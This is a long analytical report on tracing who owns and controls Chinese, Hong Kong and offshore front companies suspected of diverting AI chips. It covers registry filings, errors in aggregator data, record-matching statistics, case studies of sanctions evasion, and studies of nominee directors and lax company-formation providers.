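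#### Annual reports

Companies file a report for the previous year between 1 January and 30 June. Xinyang Municipal Government's *企业数据填报“一件事”操作指南* (2026), a guide for local filers, confirms that the window still applied in 2026. In the report, a company must publish its correspondence address, telephone number, email address, websites, investments in other companies, subscribed and paid-in capital, and any share transfers. It can choose whether to publish its assets, revenue, profit and number of employees.

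Starting with their annual reports for 2016, companies have also had to publish how many of their staff are enrolled in social insurance, under the State Administration for Industry and Commerce's *关于在企业年报中增加社保和统计事项有关问题的通知* (2016), a notice on adding social-insurance data to the reports. This number is one of the better clues to whether a company does any work of its own. If a firm ordered thousands of chips but reported no insured staff, someone else presumably installed and ran them, though a sister company might legitimately employ the engineers.

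Dates are hard to interpret here too. The Yueyang Administration for Market Regulation tells companies to give contact details as of the day of filing and most other information as of 31 December. A telephone number in a report for 2024 may therefore date from June 2025. If the company instead filed that report in January 2025 and the next one in June 2026, the January number would remain the latest in its annual reports for about 17 months. Companies can correct a report, but the system shows both the old and new versions, so a searcher may be able to see what changed.

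### China's closed beneficial-ownership filings

The public shareholder data do not show who benefits from a company or controls it, as the People's Bank of China, the central bank, acknowledged in its explanatory note on the draft measures. The final *受益所有人信息管理办法* (2024), which the bank issued with the market regulator, therefore introduced a separate beneficial ownership filing from 1 November 2024. The filing covers companies, partnerships and Chinese branches of foreign companies, and those that already existed had until 1 November 2025 to submit it. The law firm Shaohe reported in *Only One Week Left to Complete Ultimate Beneficial Owner (UBO) Filing* (2025) that, just before the deadline, local authorities and banks were urging companies to file, which suggests that a fair number had not.

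A beneficial owner under these rules meets at least one of three tests:

- owning 25% or more of the company, directly or indirectly
- being entitled to 25% or more of its profits or votes
- controlling it in fact, alone or with others

The control test is broad and includes deciding who becomes legal representative, directing the company's income and spending, or having long-term use of its main assets. If nobody meets any test, the company names the person who runs it from day to day. State-owned companies name their legal representative. A company with registered capital of no more than RMB 10 million (about US$1.4 million) can skip the filing if all its shareholders are individuals and it promises that nobody else controls it or profits from it, though a front company could make that promise falsely.

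The public cannot read the filings. State bodies can request them for official work, and banks and certain other businesses can consult them for anti-money-laundering checks, but all must keep the data confidential. In a Q&A on the measures, the People's Bank of China contrasted this approach with Britain's public register and likened it to the closed systems of Singapore and the United States. A company that refuses to correct an inaccurate filing faces a fine of up to RMB 50,000 (about US$7,000), less than many individual AI chips cost. The central bank's *金融机构客户受益所有人识别管理办法* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires banks themselves to take reasonable steps to verify their customers' beneficial owners.

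Chinese company law also uses the term "de facto controller", which is easy to confuse with "beneficial owner". Conventus Law explains that a de facto controller, unlike a beneficial owner, can be a company. The US headquarters test depends on the parent company, so a document identifying a de facto controller may be more useful for applying it than one naming only a person. Dune's filing, if accurate, would name Ms East but would not mention Alder, because Alder is not a Chinese company.

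### How aggregators build their databases

The Chinese services Qichacha and Tianyancha copy records from the Publicity System and add material such as court cases, tenders and trademarks. OpenCorporates, a British company, gathers official register entries from many countries. The American firms Sayari and WireScreen sell ownership charts to government agencies, banks and researchers. WireScreen specialises in China, and its co-founder is David Barboza, a former New York Times reporter.

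Aggregators can take data from a register in bulk, copy its web pages one at a time, query it live when a customer asks, or buy records from another supplier. A live query returns what the register holds that day, including any changes made since a stored copy was last updated. Know Your Customer advertises more than 140 live connections to registries.

Next, the service joins the files. If a Hong Kong file and a Chinese file carry the same social credit code, a program can link them reliably. Often they have no number in common, so the program has to compare names, addresses or dates of birth and accept matches above some level of similarity. Finally, the service turns each shareholding into a link between an owner and a company, follows the links upwards and calculates who is at the top of the chain.

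Databases such as Qichacha and Tianyancha label people as a company's likely controller or ultimate beneficiary, which they calculate from public shareholdings. The labels can look official, but they don't come from the central bank's closed filings.

### Calculating an ownership chain

Suppose Dune also has a buyer inside China. Ms East owns 60% of Dune, Dune owns 55% of a holding company called Gorse, and Gorse owns 51% of Hazel, which buys servers. Mr Gull owns the other 49% of Hazel.

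To find Ms East's economic share of Hazel, multiply the percentages along the chain:

0.60 × 0.55 × 0.51 = 0.168, or 16.8%

If Hazel paid out RMB 100 million in profits and each company passed on everything it received, Ms East would receive about RMB 16.8 million and Mr Gull RMB 49 million. Mr Gull is much the larger owner by share of profits alone.

Ms East nevertheless controls Hazel. Under the Company Law, shareholders normally vote in proportion to their capital, and more than half of the votes is enough to choose the directors. She can therefore choose Dune's directors, who decide how Dune votes in Gorse. Gorse's directors then decide how Gorse votes in Hazel, where its 51% outvotes Gull's 49%. Her multiplied share falls at every step, but she keeps control as long as each holding in the chain is a majority. But changing Hazel's articles or registered capital takes two-thirds of the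 votes, so Gull can block either change.

An aggregator that multiplied percentages and applied a 25% threshold would list Gull as Hazel's beneficial owner and omit Ms East. The Chinese rules would include her under the control test. DIFC's guidance, *Determining UBOs under UBO Regulations*, counts anyone who controls a corporate shareholder that holds at least 25% of the company. A DIFC company in Hazel's position would therefore report her, because all of Gorse's 51% stake counts.

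When a person has more than one route to a company, the shares from each route add up. If Ms East bought 10% of Hazel from Gull in her own name, her economic share would rise to 26.8%, just over the threshold. A database that missed the purchase would still show 16.8% and leave her off its list of owners.

Even a complete set of ownership percentages can be misleading about who controls a company. The Company Law lets a company's articles allocate votes differently from capital, and the articles are not among the items it requires the authorities to publish. Someone with 10% of the capital could hold most of the votes. The calculation would also miss a private agreement like Mr Crane's with Dune.

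### Errors that aggregators add

The most common problem is outdated copies of records. A Chinese company may take 20 working days to post a share transfer, and an aggregator that refreshes its copy every three months can add another three months. During that time, the aggregator's chart will show the seller as the owner. Some services print the date they last checked a record, which may be long after the company last filed.

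Other errors arise when a program puts a date in the wrong field. EMIS, a commercial database, gives 12 April 2026 as the incorporation date of the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC). DIFC was issuing regulations in 2018, so that date is wrong and may be when somebody updated the profile. Anyone using it in BIS's check for recently founded buyers would wrongly flag DIFC.

A program can hide a real connection by splitting one person into two, but wrongly merging two people does more damage because it can place an innocent person in a suspect network. The law requires the Publicity System to show a legal representative's name, and millions of people may share the most common Chinese names. A program that treats two namesakes as one person will connect every company either of them runs. Deciding whether people or addresses match takes evidence from outside the aggregator's chart.

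Chinese names are harder to match in the Latin alphabet. 华信, 华鑫 and 华芯 are different company names, but all become "Huaxin" in standard romanisation without tone marks. The surname 陈 is usually Chen in mainland China, often Chan in Hong Kong and Tan in Singapore, so one person may appear under three spellings. org-id.guide's *Unified Social Credit Identifier (CN-USCI)* notes that the Publicity System requires the Chinese name, so an investigator who has only "Huaxin Technology" from a shipping document cannot go straight to the official record. Choosing the most plausible Huaxin from an aggregator's list is a guess, and if it is wrong, the investigator will trace the owners of the wrong company.

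An ownership chain can look complete when data for a jurisdiction is missing. If an aggregator has no ownership data for the British Virgin Islands, its chart of Alder will end at Birch, and an automated report may present Birch as the ultimate parent. Missing data for an ordinary UAE free zone can cause the same error. In *Shell Games and Power Maps* (2025), Barboza describes tracing an apparently American-owned investment one level further, to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by a senior Chinese official's relatives.

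### Checking each link

Before relying on a chain, an investigator should check every link against the original filing, although this is tedious. For Hazel, this means three Chinese records: one showing Gorse as a shareholder of Hazel, one showing Dune as a shareholder of Gorse, and one showing Ms East as a shareholder of Dune. The note on each record should include the company's name in Chinese, its social credit code, and the dates of the filing and the search. For an older order, the investigator needs the filings from that time, because an aggregator's chart may show only current shareholders.

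Small error rates add up over a chain. If each of three links has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 14%. Agreement between two aggregators does not necessarily reduce this risk, because both may have copied the same outdated entry or bought it from the same supplier.

Sometimes there is no public filing to check. For a company in an ordinary UAE free zone, a chip seller can ask the customer for its shareholder list and for the beneficial owner's written consent for the registrar to disclose ownership details. A journalist can ask too, but has less leverage. If the company refuses, the link should stay on the chart as an unverified claim, labeled with the aggregator's name and the date of its copy.

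## Shared addresses, directors and phone numbers as evidence

When an ownership chain stops at a company like Birch, an investigator can still search for other companies that share Alder's address, director, secretary or telephone number. If one of them is on the Entity List, the overlap may be the investigator's best lead, or the two companies may simply have hired the same service provider. To judge which is more likely, the investigator needs to know how often unrelated companies share the same detail.

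### From raw records to a network

Suppose Alder's Hong Kong file gives its address as "Rm 1203, 12/F, Harvest Centre, 8 Mill Street", and the file of Ivy Components, a company on the Entity List, gives "Flat 3, 12th Floor, 8 Mill St". (Ivy and both addresses are invented.) A program that compares the raw text could easily miss the connection. So the investigator first splits each address into unit, floor, building and street, and puts each part in a standard form, keeping the original text beside it. A floor plan or a visit can then show whether Room 1203 and Flat 3 are the same unit.

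Addresses are easier to match in some countries than in others. Garcia-Bernardo, Witteman and Vlaanderen (2021), in *Uncovering the Size of the Illegal Corporate Service Provider Industry*, studied Dutch companies, whose postcode and house number together identify an address. Hong Kong has no postcodes. The investigator keeps the unit number when matching addresses there, because dropping it would produce more matches but make every tenant of a forty-storey tower appear to share Alder's address. The investigator also removes endings such as "Limited" from company names, and keeps the Chinese name next to the English one.

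The next step is record matching. Comparing every pair among 100,000 records would take about five billion comparisons, so programs usually compare only records that already have something in common, such as the first word of a name. Most mistakes occur among these similar records. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) reports a test of a program that compares names by their three-letter sequences. The program wrongly matched 4.6% of unrelated pairs that shared a distinctive word, but almost none of the unrelated pairs drawn at random. A vendor's error rate measured on random pairs is therefore a poor guide to how often the program will wrongly match the records it actually compares.

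The cut-off for treating two company names as a match is partly a matter of judgment. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues chose 90% similarity after looking at examples. Vistra Management Services and Vita Management Services scored 80% but were different companies, while Sempter Fidelis and Sempter Fidelis Beheer scored 92% and belonged to one group.

For people, a standard way to weigh the evidence is the Fellegi–Sunter model. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free record-matching software from the UK's Ministry of Justice, explains it with two probabilities for each field:

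- *m* is the chance that two records agree if they refer to the same person.
- *u* is the chance that they agree if they refer to different people.

Agreement on a field multiplies the odds of a match by *m*/*u*. Two records of one person might have the same date of birth 98% of the time (*m*), while two strangers of working age share one about 0.01% of the time (*u*), so agreement on date of birth multiplies the odds by about 9,800. Agreement on sex only about doubles them. Disagreement lowers the odds, but other fields can outweigh it. In one of Splink's examples, the date of birth and city count against a match, but the forename, surname and email address still bring the probability to 99.9%.

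Splink's *Term-Frequency Adjustments* shows how to reduce the weight of a match on a common name, such as Jack, and increase it for a rare one, such as Portia. According to the guide, the parts of a name are not independent. "Mohammed Khan" can be a fairly common full name in a dataset where neither name is especially common on its own, so the program needs the frequency of the full name. A very rare spelling may be a typing error that two records share, and Splink lets users limit the extra weight such a match receives.

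An investigator can avoid wrongly treating two people with the same name as one person by keeping their records separate until better evidence links them. The database in *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026), a study of Swiss register data, stores namesakes as separate profiles attached to a shared "NameHub".

The investigator can now draw the network as a chart in which each company, address, director, secretary and telephone number is a point. A line joins each company to every detail in its file and is labelled with the dates when that detail applied. Drawing the details as points keeps the chart readable, because fifty companies at one address need only fifty lines, while joining every pair of companies directly would take 1,225. The dates show whether companies shared a detail at the same time, since Alder and Ivy may have used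 Room 1203 three years apart.

The next step is to discount details that many companies share. *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered* (Bingham, 2026) analysed offshore records in which a single address could link about 37,000 entries. It used a common formula that gives a shared detail a weight of one divided by the natural logarithm of the number of entries attached to it. An address with four entries gets 0.72, and one with 37,000 gets 0.095. That discount seems far too small for this purpose, since about eight worthless overlaps would count as much as one good one. Dividing one by the number of entries itself would give 0.25 and 0.00003.

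An address used by many companies still belongs on the chart, but with a low weight. A service provider that keeps appearing in separate cases is worth investigating in its own right. BIS has also put some Hong Kong addresses on the Entity List, regardless of which companies use them.

The last step is to check each surviving link by hand in the original filings and look for an innocent explanation that can be tested. For instance, if Alder and Ivy share a room because they use the same service provider, unrelated companies should be using the room too.

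### Which overlaps are worth most

The table ranks the usual signals from least to most likely to arise by chance. The order is a rule of thumb, and the number of companies that share a particular detail can change it.

| Shared detail | How easily unrelated companies come to share it |
|---|---|
| Email address | Rarely, unless it belongs to an agent who files for many clients |
| Telephone number | Rarely, with the same exception |
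| Director | Rarely, if the person sits on few boards and an identity number also matches |
| Same unit | Rarely in an ordinary office, routinely at a service provider's |
| Name pattern | Rarely for a coined word, often for a popular one such as Huaxin |
| Secretary | Often, because small companies hire the same firms |
| Formation date | Constantly |

Shared telephone numbers and email addresses are among the stronger links because companies need them to do business. A company can have a stranger receive its official mail, but it has to answer calls about a shipment. The Hong Kong company report does not include a telephone number, so investigators usually have to find one on a website, an invoice or the annual report of a related company in mainland China. Such a link was part of the background to a US case against Maxim Marchenko, who pleaded guilty in 2024 to smuggling and money laundering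 after buying American micro-displays through Hong Kong companies. *Beneath the Harbor* (Bickett, 2024) reports that the Russian buyer shared its address with an electronics reseller that BIS had put on the Entity List, and a phone or internet address with another firm.

A shared director is stronger evidence of a link between two companies when that director sits on few boards. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues found that about half of the Dutch directors running more than thirty companies were licensed service providers or worked for them, compared with about one in a hundred directors with three companies. A match on a director with more than thirty companies therefore usually identifies a supplier of directors, while a match on one with three is much more likely to identify someone involved in both businesses.

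Formation dates can mislead. Hong Kong now registers nearly 700 companies a day, so two firms formed on the same day share that date with hundreds of others. Knowing that a company was formed after a particular event may not help much either. *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2025), by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, identified 55 Hong Kong companies that sent sanctioned goods to Russia between the start of 2024 and February 2025, and found that 38% were formed after the invasion of February 2022. StateWatch took this as a sign of new evasion schemes, and some of the companies probably were set up for that purpose. But companies formed in the first half of 2026 alone make up almost 8% of Hong Kong's register. At that pace, and ignoring closures, three years of new companies would make up about 45% of it. The comparison is rough because formation was probably slower in 2022, but the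 38% is hard to interpret without a figure for ordinary electronics traders.

### How far a match should raise suspicion

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 new trading firms are fronts, and an investigator compares all 1,000 with a list of companies from earlier diversion cases. Of the fronts, 60% share an address with a company on the list and 30% share a director. Among the other firms, 6% share an address and 0.5% share a director.

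Before any search, the chance that a given firm is a front is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The address search picks out 12 fronts (60% of 20) and about 59 other firms (6% of 980). Of these 71 firms, 17% are fronts, which is more than eight times the original 2%, but about five in six are not fronts.

If director matches are independent of address matches, 30% of the 12 fronts and 0.5% of the 59 other firms will have both. That makes 3.6 fronts and 0.3 other firms on average, so a firm with both matches has a 92% chance of being a front. Multiplying odds gives the same answer. The starting odds are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The address match multiplies them by 10 (60% over 6%) and the director match by 60 (30% over 0.5%), which gives 600 to 49, or about 12 to 1.

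The multiplication is only valid if the signals are independent, which Splink calls a key assumption of the model. Suppose instead that one service provider supplies both the address and the director, so that every firm with the director also has the address. The overall rates stay the same. Six fronts (30% of 20) and 4.9 other firms (0.5% of 980) then have both, so the chance of a front is 6 in 10.9, or 55%. The director match alone would give the same figure, so the address adds no evidence.

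| Group of firms | Fronts | Others | Share that are fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new firms | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Address match | 12 | 58.8 | 17% |
| Both matches, independent | 3.6 | 0.3 | 92% |
| Both matches, one provider | 6 | 4.9 | 55% |
| Both matches, one popular provider | 6 | 49 | 11% |

In the last row, the provider is also popular with honest firms, and its director sits on the boards of 5% of them. The matches then include 49 innocent companies and 6 fronts, so a matching company has an 11% chance of being a front. Treating the two matches as independent would have given 92%. Investigators can guard against this error by listing the director's other companies. If most of them use the same address and have nothing to do with chips, the two matches should count as one.

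The assumed share of fronts at the start matters as much as the signals. If only 2 of the 1,000 firms were fronts instead of 20, a firm with two independent matches would have only a 55% chance of being a front. An investigator who begins with a large unexplained order for AI servers can reasonably start above 2%, but should say what figure she used and why.

Wide searches also make coincidental overlaps more likely. If two unrelated companies have a 1 in 10,000 chance of an overlap, and the investigator compares Alder with 6,000 suspects, there is about a 45% chance of at least one such coincidence. It will look striking, especially if her report leaves out the other 5,999 comparisons.

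### 135 Bonham Strand

The two best-known studies of this kind in Hong Kong concern sanctions evasion, mostly by Russia, not AI chips bound for China. They are useful here because the buyers faced a similar problem and used the same company register.

For the New York Times investigation *The Illicit Flow of Technology to Russia*, Krolik and Mozur (2024) started with customs records of nearly 800,000 shipments of restricted electronics into Russia between July 2021 and January 2024. Each record listed the importer, exporter, chip brand, value and quantity. The shipments since the invasion of Ukraine were worth nearly $4 billion and came from more than 6,000 companies. The reporters then read hundreds of corporate filings from Hong Kong and Ontario, along with sanctions lists, website registrations and the leaked Panama Papers, to find out who owned the exporters.

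One seventh-floor office at 135 Bonham Strand, near Hong Kong's financial district, came up several times. By 2022 Alexey Chichenev, a Russian businessman living in Hong Kong, and a partner controlled at least 11 companies registered at the building. Only two of them, Kvantek and Superchip, had sold chips to Russia before the war, but others began doing so after it started. Saril Overseas, which Chichenev had taken over in 2008, had no record of exports to Russia until July 2022, when it shipped $95,000 worth of programmable chips. By 2024 it had sold nearly $9 million of restricted semiconductors.

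This is good evidence for checking which other companies share a company's address or directors. Anyone who looked up Kvantek's address and directors in early 2022 could have found Saril months before its first shipment. Saril would also have passed any test based on formation date, since it was at least 14 years old.

The Russian buyers were also linked to one another. The Bonham Strand companies had sold more than $21 million of restricted chips to Staut, a military electronics supplier that the US Treasury sanctioned in July 2023. Within months, several of the companies had switched to two apparently independent buyers, Chipdevice and Leningrad Microwaves. Russian company records and website registrations showed that both shared ownership with Staut.

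Some links appeared only in older records. Alburton Enterprises, a British Virgin Islands company that shipped over $9 million of restricted technology to Russia, had sent electrical cables there in 2019 through a firm called Levitus Trading. Levitus had once been the sole owner of Olax Finance, one of the companies at 135 Bonham Strand, so a search of current shareholders would have missed the connection. Alburton's only publicly listed director was a retiree in a Toronto suburb. He told the reporters that a businessman had paid him a small fee to be the company's local agent and that he had not heard from it for nine years. The reporters could not verify his account. If it is true, a director match on his name would have linked two companies he knew nothing about.

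Chichenev said that he did not know who was behind the companies, that he had been helping a friend of a friend in Moscow, and that the firms were closing. The Treasury sanctioned him and several of the companies in June 2024, though a sanction is not a conviction. When the article was published in July, the Treasury had taken no action against his partner.

Krolik and Mozur knew about the shipments before they looked at the address, which makes the case much stronger than a register search alone could. It also means that an error rate can't be calculated from their study. They did not count the building's other tenants, or the other clients of the law firm that was secretary to many of the companies, so we can't tell how often the same overlaps would point to an honest business. The customs data came from a company that asked not to be named, and outsiders can't readily repeat the analysis.

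### *Beneath the Harbor*

Bickett, a former sanctions lawyer in Hong Kong, wrote *Beneath the Harbor* for the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, a Washington-based advocacy group. The paper covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, and its section on Russia uses customs data from C4ADS, a non-profit that researches security threats. Hong Kong companies shipped $1.97 billion of goods to Russia between August and December 2023. About $750 million of that was in categories that Western governments consider most important to Russia's weapons industry.

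From this Bickett took a sample of goods in eleven of those categories that arrived in December 2023 and carried the name of a manufacturer from the United States, the EU or an allied Asian democracy. The sample held 6,489 cargoes, worth $63.7 million, from 206 Hong Kong companies. He then picked out suspicious companies and read their files.

Piraclinos Limited described itself online as a seller of charcoal and fertiliser. In the sample, it shipped over $2.5 million of integrated circuits and similar goods, all to a Russian company under US sanctions. Its director in 2023 held directorships at 176 Hong Kong companies, most of which, Bickett noted, appeared unrelated to trade with Russia. He concluded that she was probably a corporate services professional with little knowledge of the business. Treating a match on her name as evidence would have put well over a hundred apparently unrelated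 companies under suspicion. The useful evidence against Piraclinos was the mismatch between its website and its shipments, and its repeated changes of owner and director.

DEXP International, the largest shipper by value, is harder to judge. It sent $4.71 million of goods to one Russian company. Its sole owner was also a director of Tsy Global Solutions, formed a month after the invasion, and the two companies had the same registered address and secretary. The secretary was a consultancy firm, so the address may have come with its service. The common director is stronger evidence of a connection, but doesn't show that Tsy Global shipped anything. Neither DEXP nor its Russian customer was under US sanctions when Bickett wrote. He thought DEXP might have been shipping graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, but could not confirm it from the customs descriptions.

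Chipgoo Electronics and Chipgoo Technology share an unusual coined word, but their Hong Kong files list different owners, directors and company secretaries. Bickett left open whether the two were connected. StateWatch's *At least 200m worth of microchips, military and dual-use equipment reached Russia* later placed Chipgoo in a chart of related companies around another supplier, Woeroon. Woeroon's Hong Kong and Shenzhen companies were legally separate but shared addresses and directors. The shared name was a sensible reason to keep looking, though it would have been weak evidence by itself.

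Most of these signals would miss Corp-Link International Logistics, the most connected company in the sample. It appeared on 776 of the cargoes, as sender or as "care of" address for 21 other senders. A search for new firms with hired secretaries would have skipped it, because it had been in business since at least 2009 and one of its seven owner-directors acted as secretary. Bickett suggested that it had found a niche in shipping illicit goods, but the data do not establish this.

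Like Krolik and Mozur, Bickett chose his cases because they already looked suspicious, so they can't be used to estimate how often his warning signs are wrong. The customs entries also contain errors, such as the one for the most valuable Piraclinos cargo, which listed amplifiers from an American manufacturer that did not make amplifiers.

### Measured error rates

Academic studies measure errors, but they differ widely in what they count as a success. *Organized crime behavior of shell-company networks in procurement* (2023) summarises Mexican law as treating a company as a shell if it has a false address, lacks assets or simulates its operations. Other studies use a missing licence, a sanctions listing or a failed inspection. None of these criteria is the same as buying chips for a hidden customer.

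The Dutch study comes closest to the method in this section. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues built a network of 1.9 million companies with their directors, addresses and owners. For each director with at least three posts, they calculated 48 measures, such as the number of companies at the most common address. They then used a program to find directors who resembled 909 known to work for licensed service providers. It flagged 3,830 people, including 886 of the 909. The researchers manually checked a random sample of 100 from the other 2,944 and judged that 11 were very probably providing directors without a licence. They could not decide about roughly another fifth.

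An 11% success rate is too low to justify an accusation, but it is very useful for choosing whom to investigate. The researchers estimated that a random search would have needed a sample eleven times as large. However, they were looking for unlicensed suppliers of directors, and most of such a supplier's clients may be honest. They also relied on their own judgement to label these suppliers, not on a ruling by a court or regulator.

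Higher figures often come from easier tests. *Money laundering and the detection of bad companies* (Jofre, Bosisio and colleagues, 2021) scored three million firms in nine European countries on how complex their ownership was and on their links to secretive jurisdictions and legal vehicles. Its models detected 81% of the companies under sanctions and 70% of those with enforcement cases. Slides on the same indicators from CEPOL, the EU's police training agency, give slightly different results for sanctions. In the slides, the models caught 83.3% of sanctioned companies and cleared 87.2% of the others, and 82.8% of the companies they flagged were sanctioned.

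Those three numbers can only occur together if about two-fifths of the test sample was under sanctions. The share in real populations is far lower. If one company in 1,000 were under sanctions, the model would catch it 83% of the time and also wrongly flag about 128 others, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

Zumaya, Guerrero and colleagues (2021) had the same difficulty in *Identifying tax evasion in Mexico with tools from network science*. They analysed invoices, which a chip investigator would rarely have, and took their labels from the Mexican tax authority's list of companies that issue invoices for fictitious sales. In a test on 500 listed companies and 500 other taxpayers, a neural network flagged 448 of the listed companies and 84 of the others. On the full data, each of their two methods flagged more than 100,000 suspects, compared with a list of 8,570 known or alleged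 offenders.

Nobody can say how many of the 84 were mistakes, because some may have been offenders whom the tax authority had not yet caught. *Who's bogus?* (2018), a study of tax returns in Delhi, explains that a firm inspectors have not caught is of unknown status, and that treating it as honest distorts both the training and the test. According to *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2026), a model can still rank firms correctly if the authorities miss the same proportion of offenders everywhere, although its probabilities will be wrong. In the study's test on Greek energy firms, inspectors had already revisited two of the six highest-ranked firms and found both in breach. But chip investigators can't assume that all fronts are equally likely to be missed, because they know most about the ones that were careless with addresses and directors.

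Visiting the premises provides better evidence. *Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a model trained on tax returns from an Indian state. Inspectors visited firms the model flagged to check whether they existed, and the inspections confirmed that it was accurate. However, there was no significant rise in cancelled registrations or recovered tax compared with a random group of flagged firms that were not inspected. The paper attributes this partly to the difficulty of fitting the model into the tax department's routines.

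These programs look for suspicious companies. Finding the hidden owner is harder, as Bingham showed with records from five large offshore leaks. He removed 84,172 known links between beneficial owners and companies, then tested whether a program could restore them from the structure of the remaining network. For each link, the program had to choose between the true owner and a decoy. It ranked the true owner higher about 95% of the time when that owner had more than forty other recorded connections, but only 56% of the time when the owner had one.

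About a fifth of the owners had no other connection, and for them the result was exactly 50%. Bingham proved that no program relying only on the network's structure could do better, since one isolated name looks the same as any other. Matching names across sources helped little because almost 95% of these owners had a name that appeared nowhere else in the data. The companies that form and staff shells were easier to find, as the busiest 1% of intermediaries accounted for 63% of the links between intermediaries and companies. In Alder's case, a network search would probably lead to the firm that supplied its address well before it led to Ms East.

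## Nominee directors and undisclosed owners

The firm that gave Alder its address may also have supplied Mr Crane. Many company service providers offer directors as well as mailboxes, and a client who takes both can run a company without being listed as an officer. Public records often contain signs of this arrangement, but the proof is usually in a bank's files, a provider's client folder or someone's phone.

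### How a nominee satisfies the register

Registrars ask for a director's name, some form of identification, an address and consent. Most registration forms have no question about whose instructions the director will follow. Singapore now asks this, but relies on the company for the answer. A nominee director can therefore fill in the form truthfully and then sign whatever the client sends. He is still a full director in law. FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in Hong Kong, China* (2019) makes this point about Hong Kong, where a private promise to stay out of the business does not free him from a director's duties.

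The law lets a nominee shareholder hold shares for someone else's benefit. The nominee is the registered shareholder and so votes and collects dividends, but under a private agreement he votes as the other person directs and passes on the money. Crane's agreement with Dune is an example. Sometimes the nominee is an employee or friend who follows instructions without a written agreement, and then even a search of the office may find no record of the arrangement.

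Nominees have ordinary lawful uses. A parent company puts one of its managers on a subsidiary's board, and a stockbroker holds listed shares in its own name for thousands of customers. Some owners want privacy. A seller can also become a nominee by accident, because a Hong Kong company has up to two months to enter a buyer in its own register of members. Singapore requires companies to have a locally resident director, which adds to the demand for nominees, and foreigners without a Singapore digital identity must use a service provider to form a company there.

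The Singapore High Court's *Public Prosecutor v Zheng Jia* (2025) describes in unusual detail a business that relied on that rule. Zheng, a chartered accountant, opened a branch in Shenzhen in November 2019 to attract Chinese clients. For roughly S$1,000 to S$1,400 a year (about US$750 to US$1,050), a client got a Singapore company at Zheng's business address, with him as resident director and secretary. Investigators connected him to 384 companies. When he could no longer keep up, he recruited an unemployed man, Er Beng Hwa, at S$50 per company per year, and Er became a director of 186. Zheng told Er to sign the registration and banking forms and do nothing else.

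The clients in this scheme usually appeared openly as directors and shareholders, so a nominee director doesn't imply a hidden shareholder. One client was the sole shareholder of Ocean Wave, a company whose account later received US$64,630 from a scam. Zheng had never met him and did not know what part he played in the company. Anyone who bought the company's file would have found the names of Zheng, who knew nothing about the business, and the client, whose background Zheng had barely checked.

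### Asking for an untraceable company

Findley, Nielson and Sharman argue in *Global Shell Games* that whether the international rules on traceable ownership work depends mainly on the firms that sell companies. The rules require these firms to identify their clients. The three political scientists and their team posed as clients to learn how many firms did so.

In 2010 and 2011 the team used Google to find 3,773 providers: 1,785 in the United States, 444 in other OECD countries (mostly rich ones), 505 in offshore financial centres and 1,039 in developing countries. The researchers invented 21 consultants, gave them common male names from their supposed home countries, and disguised where their emails came from. Each consultant wanted a company to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential. He asked what it would cost and which identity documents he had to send.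 The team approached each provider twice, at least three months apart.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the results of 7,146 approaches to providers with those of a second round of just over 5,400 in 2020 and 2021. Providers counted as fully compliant if they asked for a certified copy of photo identification, and as partly compliant if they accepted an ordinary scan.

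| Response to the email | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Wanted certified photo identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Wanted an uncertified copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Wanted no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, 22% of the providers' replies offered a company without requiring any identification. On average, a customer would have had to write to about eleven providers to get such an offer.

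Offshore centres were stricter than their reputation suggests. Finding a provider there that asked for no identification took an average of more than 25 emails, against about 12 in developing countries and 10 in the OECD. The American results depend heavily on whether one counts emails or replies. Only 660 of 2,996 emails to US providers got a reply, but 274 of those replies, or 42%, asked for no identification, compared with 16% of replies outside the United States. As a share of emails sent, the figures are nearly equal, at 9% for American providers and 8% for the rest. Findley and colleagues think many of the American firms that didn't reply deal only with domestic clients. If so, the 42% is a better guide to a foreign buyer's chance of avoiding an identification request once he has found a firm willing to serve him.

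The study's experiment randomly varied the email. Some versions made the client look like a money launderer, a corrupt official or a terrorist financier, according to the original paper, also called *Global Shell Games*. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, describes other versions that cited international law, warned of penalties or appealed to norms of proper behaviour, and a plain email used for comparison. A provider that took the rules seriously should have demanded more from a riskier client. But *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that an offer to pay extra reduced compliance, and that mentioning international law made no significant difference. Signs of corruption reduced both replies and compliance.

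These figures measure what providers offered in reply to the researchers' email inquiries. A firm that asked for no identification at first might have asked for a passport before it filed the papers. The test is also lenient about nominees, which matters for chip fronts. A provider that collected a certified copy of Crane's passport would have scored as fully compliant, although Crane was acting for Dune. A customer with a willing nominee can therefore pass an identity check that would stop an anonymous customer.

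### A decade of new rules

Findley and colleagues compared the two rounds and concluded that compliance had not improved and may have got worse. The rise in providers asking for no identification is small. The fall in those asking for a certified copy, from 9.7% to 5.6% of emails, is stronger evidence of a decline. But the second list of providers came from a more thorough search, and some firms had closed between rounds, so part of the change may be due to differences between the two lists.

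They also compared the first round with an index of financial-transparency laws in 61 jurisdictions. Providers tended to be more compliant in places that had stricter laws in 2010. The researchers call the relationship relatively strong, but the laws accounted for only 17% of the variation in compliance. So a chip seller who knows that a buyer comes from a well-regulated jurisdiction knows rather little about the firm that formed it.

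The second round ended in 2021, before several of the most relevant reforms. Singapore's nominee registers and provider law date from 2025, and China's beneficial-ownership filings from late 2024. Caixin's *Inside the U.K.'s China-Linked Shell Company Factory* (2026) notes that in 2025 Britain began requiring directors and controllers to prove their identity. That should stop people from inventing a director, but a real nominee can still pass the check. In the United States, Congress had passed a law requiring companies to report their owners to a non-public Treasury database, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country.

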